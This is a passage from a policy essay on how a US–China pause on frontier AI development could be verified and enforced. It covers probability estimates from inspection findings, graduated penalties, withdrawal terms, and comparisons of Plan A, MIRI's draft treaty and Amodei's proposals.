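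Many findings will still be ambiguous. Suppose US officials put the chance of a secret Chinese project at 10%, and a satellite then shows unexplained cooling equipment at a factory. If such equipment would appear in 80% of cases with a secret project and 20% of cases without one, the chance rises to 31%. Inspectors then ask to visit. If 70% of cheating governments would refuse, compared with 20% of honest ones, a refusal raises the chance to 61%. If China admits the inspectors and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 4%, assuming they would find a real project three times out of four.

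None of these results would justify ending a pause at once, because ending one by mistake is expensive. In Gan's example, a working pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other side cheats 0.6. If p is the chance that China is cheating, Washington does better to restart only when

0.6 × p + 2.5 × (1 − p) < 1.0, which means p > 79%

Whether to restart depends on how bad it would be to lose. If Washington assigned a value of zero to waiting while China cheated, the threshold would drop to 60%, and the refused inspection would be just enough evidence to meet it. Two officials could therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about restarting. Smaller responses would let them act before they settle that disagreement.

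### Responding to a breach

The response should grow with both the harm and the certainty.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Late or incomplete declaration | Private query with a two-week deadline, then extra inspections |
| Refused inspection or undeclared site | Rented compute stops, and the other side prepares to restart |
| Confirmed breach with a limited gain | Chip restrictions return, and the other side may do an equal amount of training |
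| Confirmed breakout | The other side resumes development at once |

Some of these responses should be automatic, because leaders can find reasons to avoid a confrontation, as Washington did over the Phase One purchases. One model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which let any remaining party report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue Iran's relief, which any permanent member could veto. This meant that no permanent member could use its veto to block the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

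Under a similar clause for AI, chip restrictions would return unless both governments agreed to keep them suspended. The clause should protect China in the same way, for example by letting it restore its controls on rare earths if the United States broke the agreement. Automatic penalties suit violations that are easy to establish, such as a refused inspection, but they would be dangerous if a disputed sensor reading could trigger them.

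Threatening to resume development deters violations only if the complying side can restart quickly, but the other side may mistake preparations to restart for a plan to cheat. The agreement should therefore specify what each side may keep ready for a restart and let inspectors check it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a harsher deterrent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that needs no agreement. Under it, a country that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and could eventually bomb data centres. To reduce the danger of a wider war, the paper recommends that governments make the stages of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far from cities.

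In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, but decided against it. China now has nuclear weapons, and its armed forces might use the same data centres as its AI companies, so Beijing could mistake a limited strike on one for the start of a larger war.

Sabotage also has practical weaknesses. A copy of a finished model can survive the destruction of the building where a company trained it. A cyberattack usually depends on a flaw that the target doesn't know about, so a government can't reveal enough to make its threat convincing. According to Longterm Wiki, critics at MIRI and RAND also object that the red lines are unclear. Governments will probably keep sabotage in reserve whatever they sign, but an agreement should not list it as a penalty, because that would give each side a legal excuse to attack over disputed evidence.

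### Duration, reviews and withdrawal

A first pause of about 18 months would fit Gan's example, and a cap on new chips would allow a longer one. The parties should review the terms every six months, because better training methods can make an old limit on compute too loose.

Even a well-run agreement should not depend on lasting for generations. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons. Political support decays, as it did for New START and the Iran deal. The longer the agreement lasts, the more time any hidden chips have to produce something dangerous. And better chips and methods may eventually allow a small laboratory to build what now takes an enormous data centre, and inspectors could then no longer find every project.

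Arms control treaties usually let a member leave after three to six months' notice. North Korea shows how little such a clause can achieve by itself. In January 2003 it said its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. In 2006 it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor it had run while still a member.

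An AI agreement's notice period should be at least as long as the other side needs to resume the work it had stopped, and inspectors should stay until the last day. Access to rented compute should end as soon as a country gives notice, so that it can't collect the benefits and then leave. A government could still expel the inspectors early, but that would clearly be deliberate rather than an administrative problem, and the other side could resume its work immediately. Six months' notice would also protect Beijing if a new American president wanted to leave at once.

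### How three proposals would handle a Chinese violation

The Plan A scenario relies on making large-scale cheating nearly impossible. The United States and China sign an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. They jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that the other side can audit. Each country regulates its own companies while others verify compliance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project.

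The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If China used the other 1.5% for a secret programme, that programme would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the agreement, according to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. The project puts the programme's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. These estimates assume that the monitoring works. Friedman objects that the plan allows about three years to get from immature prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's chips.

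A reader of the project's blog raised another objection. China would gain by signing and cheating even if its secret programme failed, because the agreement would slow America. The argument leaves out that China's declared projects would slow down too. But it is true that a failed programme costs China little if nobody discovers it, so a low chance of success can't deter cheating by itself. Gan's values suggest how much detection would be needed. Success is worth 0.7 more to China than compliance, and getting caught costs it 1.5:

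chance of detection needed = 10% × 0.7 ÷ 1.5 = about 5%

That is a low bar, provided that China believes detection would bring back the race.

Plan A also gives each country a drastic way to respond to an open breach by the other. Each country places its data centres where the other can destroy them, and its chips need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other to keep running. In the version described in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, nearly all the American data centres are in Mongolia. The response has to be fast because chips and banned software techniques accumulate during the agreement, and Forethought explains that a country that suddenly used those techniques could leap ahead almost at once.

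*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for having no procedure to settle disputes short of that destruction. When the two governments in the scenario disagree over a new training method, their presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but warnings of dangerous AI would come from experts who disagree with each other. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might also trigger the destruction for its own advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and asked for better proposals. The criticism is stronger than the reply, because small, disputed breaches are the most likely kind and few governments would wreck both countries' computers over one.

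MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require more restraint. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous development, track chips and restrict research. The main limit on training is 10^24 operations, which is so low that inspectors would have to find quite small sites. Members could take protective action, including sabotage, against a dangerous project whether or not the country behind it had signed, so China could not escape this by withdrawing. Allowing such action makes sense if a single violation could kill everyone, but it carries the same risk of war over ambiguous evidence as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that verification could leak secrets.

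Amodei's proposals leave the United States least exposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries coordinate their limits, and that both then seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. His November essay adds domestic rules, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. The United States would keep its export controls throughout.

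A Chinese violation would do limited harm under this plan, because American companies would still be developing AI. But the plan uses up part of the American lead. If China is only three months behind, one 90-day wait could erase the lead entirely, unless slower American progress also slowed China. The plan also offers Beijing little in return for its restraint.

In November Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that in December he said he would support a verifiable global pause that included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubted such an agreement could last and preferred measures such as national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation.

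### Matching the terms to the risk

A government may be very likely to keep one obligation and very likely to break another, so negotiators should estimate the risk for each obligation separately. The percentages below are the chance that China would secretly commit a serious breach during an agreement's first term. The boundaries between rows are judgements. A limit whose breach could be disastrous belongs one row further down than its percentage alone would place it.

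| Expected risk of violation | Suitable obligations | Monitoring | What to offer | Response to a breach | Duration and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: below about 10% | Incident reports and human control of nuclear weapons; a pause only if both governments fear losing control of AI | Drills for the incident channel; inspections for a pause | The same duties on both sides | Private query, then public protest; restart if a pause fails | Several years, with regular reviews and three to six months' notice |
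| Middling: about 10 to 40% | Compute declarations, a high cap on training runs and a cap on new chips | Permanent inspectors at large sites and short-notice visits elsewhere | A common ceiling, rented compute, and no tighter chip controls while China complies | Automatic return of restrictions; resumed development after a confirmed breakout | 18 months to three years, with six-monthly reviews and six months' notice under inspection |
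| High: above about 40% | Only rules whose breach would show quickly and do little lasting harm, such as reports of accidents that harm other countries | Each side's own intelligence and testing of public models | Nothing that Washington cannot withdraw; export controls stay | Suspension of the matching American duty | One year, renewable, with immediate exit after a breach |
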